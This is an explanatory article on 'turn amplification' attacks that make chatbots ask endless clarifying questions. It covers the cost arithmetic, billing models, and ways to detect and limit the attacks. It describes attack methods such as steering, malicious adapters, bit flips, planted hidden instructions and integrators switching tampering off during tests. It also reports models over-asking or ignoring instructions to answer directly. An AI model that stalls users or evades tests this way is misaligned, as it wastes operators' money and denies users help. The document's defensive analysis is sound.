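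LoopTrap interferes with an agent's decision about whether it has done enough to stop, which is closer to a chatbot's decision about whether it has enough information to answer. If the chatbot consults documents that outsiders can edit, planted text might make it keep asking for more details. Honest customers would be answering the questions, so the attacker wouldn't have to write or pay for any of the conversation. None of these studies tested this attack.

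TokenTrap is more directly relevant, because it uses up resources through repeated rounds in which the target rereads earlier text. The generic request to continue shows that those rounds can use substantial resources even when the messages are trivial. But that request is for more output from the chatbot, while a clarifying question is a request for information from the user. If a script answered every question with the same words, an unaltered chatbot might soon guess, give up or complete the task.

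This could change if customers use automated assistants, which can answer varied questions, don't get tired, and may have no instruction about when to leave. In these respects, they are more like the simulated users in Coalson and colleagues' experiments than like people. The long conversations in those experiments would then be a better guide to what an operator might face, provided the chatbot keeps asking questions.

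## How the cost grows with each turn, and who pays

Each question in a conversation costs more than the one before, because the model reads the whole conversation again before it replies. Suppose the operator's standing instructions take s tokens, each user message takes u and each reply takes a. On turn t, the model reads the instructions, t user messages and the t − 1 replies it has already written:

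input on turn t = s + tu + (t − 1)a

Adding this up over T turns gives

total input = Ts + uT(T + 1)/2 + aT(T − 1)/2

The model processes its instructions once per turn, so doubling the number of turns doubles the instruction tokens. The tokens from the conversation grow faster, because the model processes all earlier messages again each turn. Over T turns, it processes the user's first message T times, the second T − 1 times and the last once, a total of T(T + 1)/2. It also processes every reply except the last again on each later turn. In a long conversation, doubling the number of turns therefore roughly quadruples the input. The output is only Ta tokens, where a is the length of a reply, because the model generates each reply once.

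### Ten questions compared with one answer

A ten-turn conversation might have 500 tokens of instructions, user messages of 40 tokens each and replies of 110 tokens each, about the length of the steered Llama3-8B's replies to arithmetic problems. Over the ten turns, the model reads 5,000 tokens of instructions, 2,200 of user messages and 4,950 of its own replies, or 12,150 in total, and writes 1,100. If it had answered the request immediately, it would have read 540 tokens and written perhaps 300.

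Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. At those prices the ten questions cost 7.1 cents and the direct answer costs 0.8 cents, so the stalled conversation is 8.7 times as expensive.

The first question costs 0.44 cents, about half as much as the answer. After two questions, the operator has spent more than the answer would have cost, and the user still has no answer. The tenth question costs almost a cent. If the conversation somehow reached a hundred turns, the last question would cost 6.4 cents and the whole conversation $3.41.

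The bill depends heavily on the model. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, so the multiple is still 8.7, but the ten questions cost less than a fifth of a cent. For a million such conversations, an operator would pay about $70,600 with Opus and $1,765 with Haiku.

Output costs five times as much as input on both of these models, and also on OpenAI's GPT-6 models and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A higher ratio lowers the attack's cost relative to a direct answer, because a direct answer consists mostly of output. OpenAI charges eight times as much for output as for input on GPT-5.3-Codex, which would lower the multiple in the example to 7.1.

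Hidden reasoning has the opposite effect. Providers charge for it as output. Recent Claude models also keep earlier reasoning in the conversation by default, where it counts as input on later turns, according to Anthropic's *Prompt caching* guide. Suppose the model writes 400 tokens of reasoning before every reply, including the direct answer. The ten questions then cost 22 cents, almost 14 times the 1.6 cents for the direct answer.

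### What prompt caching saves

Prompt caching lowers the price of text that the model has already processed, which accounts for 10,260 of the 12,150 input tokens in the example. If the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for those tokens and full price for the rest, the ten questions cost 3.4 cents, about four times as much as a direct answer.

Real price lists have more conditions. Providers may charge extra for storing text, refuse to store short prompts, and delete stored text after a while. The table applies some of these rules to the same conversation, at $4 and $20 per million tokens in every row.

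| Billing rule | Cost of ten questions | Compared with a direct answer at 0.82 cents |
|---|---|---|
| No caching | 7.1 cents | 8.7 times |
| Earlier text at a tenth of the price, no other conditions | 3.4 cents | 4.1 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5, user replies quickly | 3.4 cents | 4.1 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, user replies quickly | 4.7 cents | 5.7 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5, cache expires before every reply | 8.3 cents | 10.1 times |

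For Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store text in the cache and a twentieth of the input price to reuse it. Here, the savings on reuse almost cancel out the extra charge for storage. The minimum length for caching is 512 tokens, so the first request, at 540, barely qualifies. An operator that caches from the start also pays the extra storage charge on direct answers, which slightly lowers the multiples in the Opus rows.

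OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* page lists the same $4 and $20, which are promotional prices that OpenAI promised to keep until at least 21 November 2026. OpenAI charges a tenth of the input price for reused text, but it doesn't store text shorter than 1,024 tokens. The example conversation reaches that length on the fifth turn and gets its first discount on the sixth. Many conversations about simple requests would end before then.

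The last row shows the cost when the user answers slowly. Anthropic's cache lasts five minutes by default, counted from the start of the latest request that used it. If the user takes longer than that to answer each question, the operator pays to store the whole conversation again every time and never gets the discount, so caching costs more than not caching. Anthropic sells a one-hour cache for twice the input price, and OpenAI's standard cache lasts at least 30 minutes. Google charges a tenth of the input price for reused text on Gemini 3.8 Flash, plus an hourly storage fee.

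The discount also disappears if any text near the start of the prompt changes. Anthropic warns developers about putting the current time before the user's message, because the provider then finds no match and charges full price. An integrator that wanted to inflate the bill could put the time there deliberately.

Caching makes the rereading cheaper, but the amount of rereading still grows with the square of the number of turns. With Opus 5.5 and a user who replies quickly, a hundred turns would cost about 45 cents, which is far below $3.41 but still more than 50 times the price of an answer.

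### The multiples in the attack study

Coalson and colleagues report that steering multiplied input tokens by 88.2 on average, output tokens by 4.6 and cost by 9.6. They calculated the cost assuming no caching and an output price five times the input price. The hidden instruction and the forced opening multiplied the cost by 3.2 to 3.7.

An 88-fold increase in input raises the cost by much less than 88 times because input accounts for very little of the cost of a direct answer. In the 200-fold case, Mistral-22B with the demanding user, the unaltered model processed 38 input tokens per everyday request and generated 327 output tokens, so input made up about 2% of the cost. After the attack, the model processed 7,646 input tokens and generated 1,359 output tokens. At the study's price ratio, this raises the cost to 8.6 times the original, which is below the study's average.

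The 38 tokens are little more than the user's request. A commercial chatbot usually has standing instructions as well, which shrink the input multiple. If the operator had added 500 tokens of instructions, Mistral-22B would have processed 538 input tokens before the attack and about 12,150 during it, or 23 times as many. With 2,000 tokens of instructions, the multiple would be 13. As the instructions get longer, the multiple approaches the number of turns, which was nine here. The cost multiple hardly changes, at 8.7 and 8.8, so it is the better number to apply to other chatbots.

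The average of 88.2 also depends on the method of averaging. Coalson and colleagues took the mean of the multiples for 16 combinations of model, task and user. These multiples range from 13 to about 200, and the highest occur where the unaltered model processed the fewest input tokens. Adding up all the tokens instead gives an average of 155 input tokens before the attack and 7,739 during it. An operator with the same mix of conversations would see this increase of about 50 times on its bill.

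The paper reports that the adapters increase costs by 3.8 to 15.2 times. The upper figure is hard to reproduce, since the published token averages give at most 12.6 times with the same price ratio. The 25 bit flips increase costs by 2.2 to 2.8 times, even on the arithmetic problems, where they barely lengthened conversations.

All of these costs are theoretical. The price ratio comes from Anthropic's price list, but the researchers altered freely available models, which an operator would often run on its own or rented machines. Such an operator pays for the machines whether or not they are busy, and its bill rises only if it has to add more.

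### People leave, but software may not

The calculations so far assume that the user answers every question. Suppose instead that after each question, 70% of the remaining users carry on. The expected number of turns, out of a possible ten, is then

1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + … + 0.7⁹ = (1 − 0.7¹⁰)/(1 − 0.7) ≈ 3.2

The expected cost in the worked example falls from 7.1 cents to 1.8 cents, which is 2.2 times the cost of a direct answer. The 4% of users who reach the tenth question account for about 16% of the cost, because later turns cost more. An operator that multiplies the average number of turns by the price of an early turn will therefore underestimate the bill.

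The 70% is an assumption. There seem to be no published figures on how many clarifying questions people answer before they give up on a commercial chatbot. For a rough comparison, a constant chance of about 74% or 83% that the user continues would produce averages similar to those in M R and colleagues' image-description experiment. With a limit of ten turns, a conversation would then last 3.7 to 5.0 turns on average and cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much as a direct answer.

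Customers of a real chatbot could be less patient than the people in that experiment, who were working towards a bonus, or more patient if they badly need a refund or can't reach a person any other way. The chance of continuing probably also changes from one question to the next. Someone might answer two sensible questions but leave as soon as the chatbot repeats one.

The operator may keep paying after a user leaves the chat. The user might start a new one or phone the company, where an employee has to handle the request. Token counts don't include the cost of that call, which could easily be more than a few cents.

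If a customer's automated assistant answers every question, the chance of continuing is 100% and the full multiplier of 8.7 applies at ten turns. Without a turn cap, the total keeps rising until the conversation fills the model's context window or somebody notices.

### Who pays for the extra turns

When a provider charges by the token, the business that runs the chatbot pays for every question. An integrator between the two can profit from the extra questions. With a 20% markup on the provider's charges, it would earn 1.4 cents on the stalled conversation in the example, compared with 0.16 cents on a direct answer. The billing fraud that Coalson and colleagues suggest makes the most sense under this arrangement.

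When a chatbot's seller charges per conversation, the seller bears the loss. My AskAI, which sells customer-service chatbots, writes in its *Intercom Fin AI* that its charges depend on the number of support tickets (customers' cases). The seller then earns no more from a case with ten questions than from a case with one answer, and has to cover the extra cost. Some of the loss could return to the business using the chatbot if customers who give up later open a second ticket.

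Charging for each resolved case should protect the business even better, because a chatbot that never answers doesn't resolve the case. Intercom, a customer-service software company, charges $0.99 per outcome for its chatbot Fin. If a stalled conversation brings in no fee, Intercom loses the 99 cents and still pays for the tokens. At the Opus prices used above, the lost fee is about 14 times the token cost of ten questions, so a company paid this way has a strong reason to find the fault.

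But the protection depends on what counts as resolved. Intercom counts a case if the customer confirms that Fin's last answer was satisfactory, or if the customer leaves after that answer without asking for more help, which it calls an assumed resolution. A customer who gets tired of clarifying questions and closes the window also leaves without asking for more help. Intercom's definition doesn't make clear whether a clarifying question counts as an answer. If it does, the business would pay 99 cents, many times what the tokens cost, for a customer who got nothing. A business that pays per resolution should therefore ask its supplier how it classifies conversations that end on an unanswered question.

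Voice services also charge for time. OpenAI bills GPT-Live 1, a voice model, at $0.05 per minute, plus charges for any other models and tools. Ten 30-second exchanges would cost 25 cents before those extras, more than three times the cost of the ten written questions. Intercom charges for at most one outcome per call with the voice version of Fin, but it bills phone calls by the minute, so a business would still pay for a long call that resolved nothing.

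Anthropic charges $0.08 per hour for agents that it hosts, but doesn't charge for the time an agent spends waiting for the user's next message. A clarifying question therefore adds only the charge for its tokens and for the few seconds the model spends on it.

Extra turns with a free or flat-rate chatbot bring in no extra money, so the operator absorbs their cost. Users lose time however the chatbot is priced.

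### A larger bill is not an outage

A single stalled conversation puts little load on a server, because the model writes a short question and then generates nothing more until the user replies. Ten clarifying questions come to 1,100 tokens spread over several minutes. An attack that makes a model write enormous replies, such as ThinkTrap, can keep the server busy continuously.

The pauses between turns help less when an attacker has altered the model for everyone, because the server works on other customers' questions while one customer types. With thousands of customers, the average load depends on how many conversations begin each minute and how much work each one needs, not on the length of the pauses. If every conversation in the worked example ran to ten turns, the model would write 3.7 times as much text and read 22.5 times as much as it does when it answers directly. A service with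 little spare capacity could slow down or turn customers away.

How likely that is depends on how soon people leave. If 70% continue after each question, the model writes about a fifth more than it would for direct answers but reads five times as much. An operator can avoid much of the rereading by keeping the earlier computation in memory, but then unproductive conversations take up memory that other customers' conversations could use. OpenAI explains that each stored state is on a particular machine and that heavy traffic can send a request to a different one, where the model has to process the text again.

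Nobody has measured any of this for turn amplification. To find out whether the attack can cause an outage, researchers would have to run an altered model for many customers at once, let them pause and leave as real customers do, and record how long each one waits.

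## Detecting conversations and models that do not reach an answer

Several existing defences look for signs that someone is wasting a model's computation. Some reject prompts that contain strange strings of text, some flag unusually long replies, and some use a second model to look for harmful or erroneous content. Coalson and colleagues argue that these defences don't apply to their turn amplification attack because they look for something abnormal in a single exchange. In this attack, honest customers write the prompts, and the altered model replies with a short, polite question on the right topic, such as which region the user has in mind. The researchers didn't test the defences against the attack, but a filter seems unlikely to flag such a question.

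An operator therefore has to look at whole conversations or test the model itself.

### Warning signs in a conversation

The most direct sign is that the user's first request remains unanswered. An operator could have a separate model check for this after each reply, as the judge model does in the attack study. Having the checker read the whole conversation adds cost, but it could start after the second reply. The unaltered models in that study nearly always answered in their first reply, so most ordinary conversations would never need a check.

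An unanswered request doesn't show what went wrong, since the user may have withheld an essential fact. The questions themselves give better evidence if the chatbot

- repeats a question it has already asked;
- asks for something the user has already said;
- asks for something that would make no difference to its answer.

In the conversation about environmental issues, the chatbot's question about countries in the eighth turn shows the first two signs. A program that compares wording could miss it because the chatbot had first asked about a region. Most of the other questions, such as those about time periods and health effects, were new. They show only the third sign, because the user would have been happy with any three examples.

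The third sign is the hardest to check. Before the chatbot sends a question, a second model could draft the answers that would follow from two or three different replies. If the user would be equally happy with any of the drafts, the question is unnecessary. But at the Opus 5.5 prices used earlier, three drafts would cost about 2.4 cents, while the first question costs 0.44 cents. An operator would have to use a much cheaper model for the drafts or check only a sample of conversations.

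### How researchers count needless questions

Researchers can measure these signs more easily than operators can, because they decide in advance what the simulated user wants. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives each simulated user a short list of preferences that together settle an ambiguous request. It counts a question as repeated if the assistant has asked it before or already has the answer, and as irrelevant if it concerns nothing on the list. The simulated user responds to an irrelevant question by telling the assistant to use its best judgment.

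An irrelevant question counts for less early in the conversation, when the assistant has more reason to explore. Each one adds

1 / I^(1 − r/n)

to the total, where I is the number of sensible interpretations of the request, n is the number of preferences, and r is the number settled so far. With two interpretations and one preference, an irrelevant question adds 0.5 before the preference is settled and 1 afterwards.

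Without special instructions, the four models that Dutta and colleagues tested averaged between 0 and 0.12 repeated questions per conversation. When they told GPT-5.4 to ask for clarification whenever a request was ambiguous, it averaged 1.83 repeated questions on general-knowledge questions, 0.99 on database queries and 0.08 on charts. Its general-knowledge conversations lengthened from 1.9 to 4.2 turns. Repeated questions are normally rare enough to be a useful warning sign, but an innocent line in the operator's instructions can also cause them.

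RegretBench, a July 2026 benchmark, scores the conversation as a whole. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, define the reward as

R = U − C − P

U is 1 if the assistant ends up with the meaning the user intended and 0 otherwise. C is a penalty that grows with the number of tokens the assistant writes. P adds up other penalties, including those for questions that don't help separate the possible meanings, questions asked after the meaning is clear, and failure to answer before the limit of five questions.

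Regret is the reward of a reference strategy minus the reward of the tested model. Ta and colleagues also divide regret by how much more reward the reference strategy earns than answering immediately. On this normalised scale, 0 means the model does as well as the reference strategy, and 1 means it does no better than answering immediately. The table shows some of the results with a cooperative simulated user.

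| Model | Found the intended meaning | Average questions | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.4 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.2 | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.1 | 0.97 |
| K2-V2 | 39.1% | Almost 0 | 1.02 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.1 | 8.75 |

GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout found the right meaning about equally often, but Scout needed almost twice as many questions. K2-Think V2 asked about four of the five questions it was allowed, even though the user cooperated and nobody was trying to make it stall. Every request in the benchmark is ambiguous, so the model had some reason to ask. Still, this unaltered model came much closer to endless questioning than the four unaltered models in the attack study did.

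K2-Think V2's regret of 8.75 came much more from the amount of text it generated than from penalties. The text lowered its score by 4.58, on a scale where finding the right meaning earns 1, while penalties lowered it by only 0.48. It wrote more than ten times as much per reply as Llama 4 Scout. A model that stalls with short questions could therefore have a much lower regret, so an operator looking for turn amplification would learn more from the number of questions and the penalties.

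The penalties listed for GPT-5.4 Nano and Nemotron 3 Super seem to be ten times too high, since they don't fit the rewards printed beside them. Ta and colleagues also measure how often a model reaches the limit without answering, which is the closest of their measures to turn amplification, but their main results include it only as part of the total penalty.

LHAW, a benchmark for agents, is about longer tasks. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, removed details from office, programming and tool-use tasks and let agents question a simulated user. A judge model then looked for three forms of over-clarification:

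- repeating a question or asking for information the user has already given;
- asking for information that is clearly stated in the task;
- asking at least three questions for little improvement in the result.

In runs where the agent asked something, the judge found over-clarification in 38% of runs for GPT-5.2, 22% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 15% for Claude Opus 4.5, 12% for Gemini 3 Pro and 8% for Gemini 3 Flash.

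The high figure for GPT-5.2 doesn't mean it was stalling. On the tool-use tasks, it averaged 1.7 questions in the runs where it asked any, and being able to ask raised its success rate from 42% to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained the same 32 percentage points while asking in fewer runs and averaging 1.1 questions when it asked, so GPT-5.2's extra questions apparently achieved little on these tasks. But on the programming tasks, GPT-5.2 gained 22 points, while Sonnet seldom asked and gained nothing.

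The LHAW judge also counts putting several questions in one message as a fault. Pu and colleagues reason that users find such messages harder to answer completely. An operator that pays for every turn might prefer them, so it shouldn't adopt the benchmark's list of faults unchanged.

### When long questioning is proper

In some services, a chatbot that answers quickly is making a mistake. *When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) gives the example of a patient with chest pain whose doctor wants a diagnosis from an electrocardiogram. The shortened request leaves out the patient's age, the history of diabetes and high blood pressure, the sudden onset, and the details of the trace. Asking about these one at a time would take four questions before the chatbot answered. Zhao and colleagues note that in medicine a single missing detail can change the correct answer, and Ta and colleagues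 accept that extra confirmation may be worthwhile when the stakes are high.

Tutoring is an even clearer case. If a pupil asks for the solution to an equation, a good tutor may ask what the pupil has tried, then ask for the next step, and never state the solution. A checker that looks only for an answer to the first request would flag this kind of lesson even when it succeeds.

The normal number of questions also depends on the user. In RegretBench, Qwen 3.5 Flash averaged 1.1 questions with the cooperative user, 2.0 with a vague one and 2.3 with one who sometimes contradicted earlier statements. It averaged 2.1 when helping cooperative users choose a product. In one LHAW experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions over 300 runs when its instructions described a user waiting to help, but 124 when they described a busy executive.

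A fairer test is whether the questions bring the chatbot closer to an answer. Zhao and colleagues count a question as redundant only if the user has already supplied every missing detail. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) divides a search task into checkpoints and measures how often an agent that asks a question at a checkpoint asks the right one and then passes. An operator could judge a medical chatbot similarly, by whether each answer fills an empty field in the patient's record. But the operator would have to count every question separately, unlike the search benchmark, which counts a checkpoint once however many questions the agent asks there.

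Some false alarms will remain. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, a service with 100,000 conversations a day would get 1,000 false alarms, too many for staff to investigate. But an altered model affects most of its conversations, so the operator can watch the overall rate instead. If the share of flagged conversations jumps from 1% to 50% on the day of a software update, the update is the likely cause. Watching the overall rate wouldn't reveal a single hostile user, whose conversations would be lost among the false alarms.

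### Testing the model with clear requests

An operator can also test for the fault before customers encounter it, by sending the model requests that already contain all the information it needs and counting how often it replies with a question. Zhao and colleagues instead measure the share of clear tasks that a model answers directly.

Suppose a sound model asks back on 10% of clear requests and an altered one on 90%. The operator sends ten requests and rejects the model if it asks back on five or more. If the requests are independent, the chance that the model asks back on exactly k of them is

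P(k) = C(10, k) p^k (1 − p)^(10 − k)

where p is the chance of asking back on any one request and C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k requests out of ten. With p = 0.1, the chances for five to ten questions add up to 0.16%, so the operator would wrongly reject about one sound model in 600. With p = 0.9, the chances for zero to four questions add up to 0.015%, so it would accept about one altered model in 7,000.

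The test is this accurate because the two rates are far apart. Steered models and models with an adapter would probably fail it, since their conversations in the attack study averaged seven to ten turns. Bit-flipped models are harder to detect. After 25 bit flips, Llama3-8B averaged 2.7 turns on everyday requests. If each affected conversation ran to the ten-turn limit, only about 19% of conversations were affected, and the ten-request test would detect the model less than 3% of the time.

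A longer test solves much of this problem. A model that responds to 30% of clear requests with a clarifying question would pass the ten-request test 85% of the time. If the operator sends 100 requests and rejects any model that responds to 20 or more with a question, the same model would pass less than 1% of the time, and a sound model would fail 0.2% of the time. The requests should cover different subjects, because the bit flips had much less effect on arithmetic than on everyday requests.

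Operators can't distinguish tampering from clumsy training by using a fixed threshold. The CollabLLM model that Wu and colleagues trained asked for clarification on 28% of clear questions, so it would probably fail the 100-request test too. Comparing a new version with the previous one is more informative. The operator can also have a script answer the model's first question and check whether the next reply completes the task. This distinguishes a model that asks one unnecessary question from one that keeps asking.

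The operator should repeat the test after every change to the model, its adapters, the serving software or the standing instructions. Bits can flip while a model is running, so the operator should also run some tests through the live service at regular intervals.

Behaviour that appears only with a secret trigger, as in some of the models that Gao and colleagues tampered with, would escape detection. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) notes that tests of an adapter's behaviour need to include something close to the unknown trigger. If a chatbot stalls only when customers ask for refunds, and 1% of the test requests concern refunds, a ten-request test has a 9.6% chance of including at least one. Even if it included one, a single clarifying question in ten responses wouldn't reach the threshold.

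An integrator can cheat more simply by switching the steering off whenever it recognises a test. The operator can make tests harder to recognise by sending the requests from ordinary customer accounts at unpredictable times.

### Checking weights, adapters and activations

Questioning the model is the only method in this section with direct support from the attack study, whose measurements are in effect a long version of such a test. Coalson and colleagues tried two defences, but both add text to the prompt and neither detects anything. Nobody seems to have tested the following checks against turn amplification.

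The simplest check is to compare the model's weights with a trusted copy. The operator can calculate a hash, a short fingerprint that almost certainly changes if even one bit of the weights does. To find bits flipped by Rowhammer, the check has to read the weights in the graphics card's memory, because the file on disk is intact. An attacker who has taken over the whole computer could falsify the result. The check would also miss steering, which doesn't change the weights.

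Hashes don't help when the supplier is the attacker, because the published hash will match the tampered file. If the supplier claims to have adapted a well-known model, the operator can subtract the original model's weights from the supplier's. Apart from rounding errors, the difference is the adapter's change to the weights, even if the supplier merged the adapter into the model. The operator then has to decide whether that change is harmful, which is difficult because honest fine-tuning changes the weights too.

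Two studies suggest that harmful adapters can leave statistical traces. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) calculated 20 statistics for each adapter and trained a simple classifier to recognise backdoors, hidden faults that a trigger sets off. It correctly classified every unseen adapter in tests on three small models. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* also reports perfect separation on its own set of adapters, using little more than the size of the corrections.

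Neither method requires knowing the trigger, so both are a useful addition to tests of behaviour. But both studies were about detecting backdoors, while the turn-amplifying adapters have no trigger and were trained on friendly conversations. Their weights might look much like those of a harmless adapter that makes a chatbot more polite. Sending the chatbot ten clear requests would be a more promising test for these adapters than any weight statistic.

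An operator that runs its own model could also monitor the model's activations. It would learn a stalling direction, as the attackers did, and raise an alarm when the activations become too similar to it. Coalson and colleagues measured a rise in this similarity in Llama3-8B's stalling conversations, which is some evidence that this could work.

This is not yet a working detector. The researchers compared averages and didn't set an alarm threshold or count false alarms. A proper medical interview also takes many turns and might raise the similarity as much as a stalled conversation does. An attacker who used different example dialogues might get a different direction. An integrator that runs the software can also add its vector after the monitor takes its reading.

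### Auditing a provider from outside

A customer who reaches a model through someone else's service usually can't inspect its weights or activations. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) describes an audit for such customers, which looks for providers that secretly lengthen replies to increase the bill. Checking the token count wouldn't expose these providers, because the model really did write all the tokens.

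The researchers built five such attacks, ranging from hidden instructions to altered weights. Each made replies at least ten times longer on average. Making an attack stronger or adding a second one usually had much less effect than the first, because the model was already unlikely to end its reply early. The audit exploits this. The customer sends each question twice, once unchanged and once with a request for a longer answer, and calculates

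R = max(L₁ − L₀, 0) / (L₀ + 1)

where L₀ and L₁ are the lengths of the two replies in tokens. A question scores 2 if the second reply is no longer than the first, 1 if it is longer but R is at most 0.6, and 0 otherwise. If an honest provider's reply grows from 100 tokens to 250, the score is 0. If a dishonest provider's reply grows from 1,000 to 1,100, the score is 1. The customer asks 20 questions, adds up the three highest scores and treats a total of 3 or more as suspicious, so one odd reply can't raise the alarm.

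A provider might inflate only some of its replies, so Chen and colleagues averaged the alarm rate over every share of inflated replies, from none to all. The average across four open models was 85.1%, and rose to 94.4% with 50 questions. With 20 questions, the false alarm rate averaged less than 2% under each of three ordinary sets of instructions, but it reached 7.3% for one model told only to be helpful.

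The researchers then audited 15 commercial services and flagged seven. They stress that this doesn't prove manipulation, since they couldn't see how the services worked. Another reason for caution is that newer models may respond differently to a request for a longer answer than the four open models on which the researchers developed the audit. All seven flagged services advertised GPT-5.4 or a later model, and all four services that advertised the older GPT-4o mini scored zero.

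The audit measures the length of single replies, so it wasn't designed to find extra turns. It might still flag a stalling model, because a clarifying question probably wouldn't get much longer when the customer asked for a longer answer. The audit would then identify the wrong fault, but the customer could find the right one by reading the replies.

A better audit for turn amplification would still test the provider from outside, but count turns instead of tokens. The customer could send the same clear requests to the provider and to a trusted copy of the model, then compare how many turns each takes to answer. Differences in hidden instructions could still cause false alarms. Chen and colleagues tested an older audit that compares a provider's replies with those of a trusted copy. It wrongly flagged about 5% of honest setups with no added instructions, but 35 to 37% of those with harmless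 added instructions. Counting turns on clear requests should be less sensitive to such differences, because instructions about tone or safety are unlikely to prompt clarifying questions.

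## Limiting the number of turns and the money spent

Coalson and colleagues tried two defences. The first is an instruction to the model to answer every request directly and completely, and to ask clarifying questions only when necessary. The second places five direct answers to everyday requests before each conversation, as examples for the model to imitate. They tested both on Llama3-8B with everyday requests and the cooperative user. The table shows the average number of turns, out of a maximum of ten.

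| Attack | No defence | Instruction to answer directly | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Hidden instruction to ask questions | 8.5 | Not tested | 1.8 |
| Forced opening | 3.3 | 6.4 | 4.5 |
| Steering | 8.5 | 8.9 | 6.5 |
| Adapter, rank 16 | 8.4 | 8.7 | 7.0 |
| 25 bit flips | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.5 |

The instruction shortened conversations only with the bit-flipped model. It didn't help against steering or the adapter, and it almost doubled the length of conversations with the forced opening, for reasons that aren't clear.

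The examples worked better, especially against the hidden instruction. Coalson and colleagues suggest that examples influence a model more than instructions do. But the steered model still took 6.5 turns, and the examples cost more than they saved because the model has to process them again on every turn. Input in steered conversations rose from about 6,400 tokens to 12,000, and output rose by a third. If output costs five times as much as input, as the study assumes, the examples make a steered conversation 64% more expensive.

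Even without an attack, the examples made a request about 4.5 times as expensive, multiplying input tokens by 58 and output tokens by 2.7. Input grew so much because it originally averaged only 52 tokens. For a chatbot that already has 500 tokens of standing instructions, it would grow about sixfold. Prompt caching would lower the charge for input, but the longer answers alone cost 2.6 times as much as the whole request did without the examples.

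The instruction made ordinary requests about 22% cheaper because the answers got shorter. An operator could reasonably include it for that reason, but it offers little protection. An integrator that controls the serving software could also delete either defence before the model reads it.

### Stopping after a fixed number of questions

With a turn cap, software outside the model counts the questions and steps in after a fixed number, whatever the model does. In the earlier cost example, a direct answer costs 0.82 cents. The table shows what the same conversation would cost if the chatbot asked some questions first and then answered normally.

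| Conversation | Cost | Compared with a direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| One question, then an answer | 1.3 cents | 1.6 times |
| Three questions, then an answer | 2.5 cents | 3.0 times |
| Five questions, then an answer | 3.9 cents | 4.8 times |
| Ten questions and no answer | 7.1 cents | 8.7 times |

A cap of three questions removes most of the extra cost of a ten-turn attack. It also limits the loss from a badly tuned model or a user who withholds an essential fact, so the operator doesn't need to know why a conversation isn't making progress.

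The software should count only the clarifying questions that the chatbot asks before the current request is complete, because a limit on all turns would interrupt a customer who asks for five different things and gets five good answers. It can't rely on question marks to identify these questions, since "Please tell me which region you mean" is also a clarifying question. A user can reset the count by starting a new conversation, so stopping a hostile user also requires a limit per account.

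The main difficulty is deciding what to do when the conversation reaches the cap. If the software closes the chat, the operator saves money but the user gets no answer. The software could instead tell the model to answer now. An unaltered model would probably comply, but an altered one can't be relied on to, since steered models in the attack study kept asking questions even when users were demanding or when they were instructed to answer directly.

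### Handing over to a second model

The operator could instead have a different model give the answer. Nobody seems to have tested this against turn amplification, but the attacks suggest what the second model would need.

The second model shouldn't share the first model's fault. If the operator got the first model from a dishonest supplier, the second should come from someone else. If an integrator is steering the first model, the request has to bypass that integrator's software, or the integrator can steer the second model too. If an attacker has flipped bits in the first model's memory, a fresh copy of the same model is enough, provided it runs on another machine or the attacker can't corrupt the memory again.

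The second model probably shouldn't read the whole conversation, since nine rounds of questions about environmental issues were enough to make the ordinary Falcon3-10B ask a tenth. The software could pass on just the user's messages, which contain the request and every fact the user has supplied. But replies such as "yes" or "the second one" would be hard to understand without the questions, so a short list of facts would be better still.

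In the worked example, passing on only the user's messages lowers the total cost of three questions and an answer from 2.5 cents to about 2.4 cents. The second model could also be cheaper than the first. If Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote the answer after three questions from Opus 5.5, the conversation would cost about 1.5 cents, nearly all of it for the questions.

Handing over to a second model also helps the operator find out why the first kept asking questions. If the second model regularly answers the requests that the first kept asking about, the problem is probably in the first model, but if it asks for the same missing fact, the user probably did leave out something essential.

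### How many questions to allow

In February 2023, Microsoft limited its Bing chatbot to five turns per conversation because long conversations could confuse the model. The company wanted to prevent strange replies rather than to control costs, and it soon began to raise the limit.

More recent evidence comes from agents. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, gave an agent vague requests from simulated customers of a shop and an airline. After each tool call, a second model called the clarifier could ask the customer a question. The researchers varied the maximum number of questions per task:

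- With no questions, the agent completed about 15% of the tasks in an average of 24.2 steps.
- With a limit of two, it took fewer steps, 22.1, but completed no more tasks.
- As the limit rose from 6 to 16, success kept rising, to more than 21% at its best, and the number of steps fell from 26.5 to 23.6.
- Above 16, the number of steps rose to 25.1 and success levelled off or fell, especially on the airline tasks.

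Deng and colleagues think too many questions clutter the conversation and distract the agent. Vijayvargiya and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about unanswerable questions in bug reports.

The exact numbers may not be reliable because there were only 50 airline tasks. The average gives the two businesses equal weight, so one airline task changes it by a full percentage point in a single run. The best result is also higher than the 18% the agent achieved in another experiment, where it had the customer's complete request from the start. Asking more questions shouldn't work better than having the complete request, so the two experiments probably aren't comparable.

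Sixteen would also be a poor limit for a chatbot that serves people. The people in the image-description study stopped after a median of three answers, whereas simulated customers don't get tired. Improving the questions is more promising than raising the limit. A small clarifier that Deng and colleagues trained asked an average of 1.3 questions per task, and the agent's success rate rose from 15.4% to 17.8%. A larger, untrained clarifier, Qwen3-14B, asked an average of 5.1 questions and raised the success rate only to 16.3%.

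### When a tool keeps adding to the bill

A spending limit can be enforced without deciding what counts as a question. The most detailed test of such limits is Zhang and colleagues' September 2026 study of denial of wallet, which is about agents that use a malicious tool.

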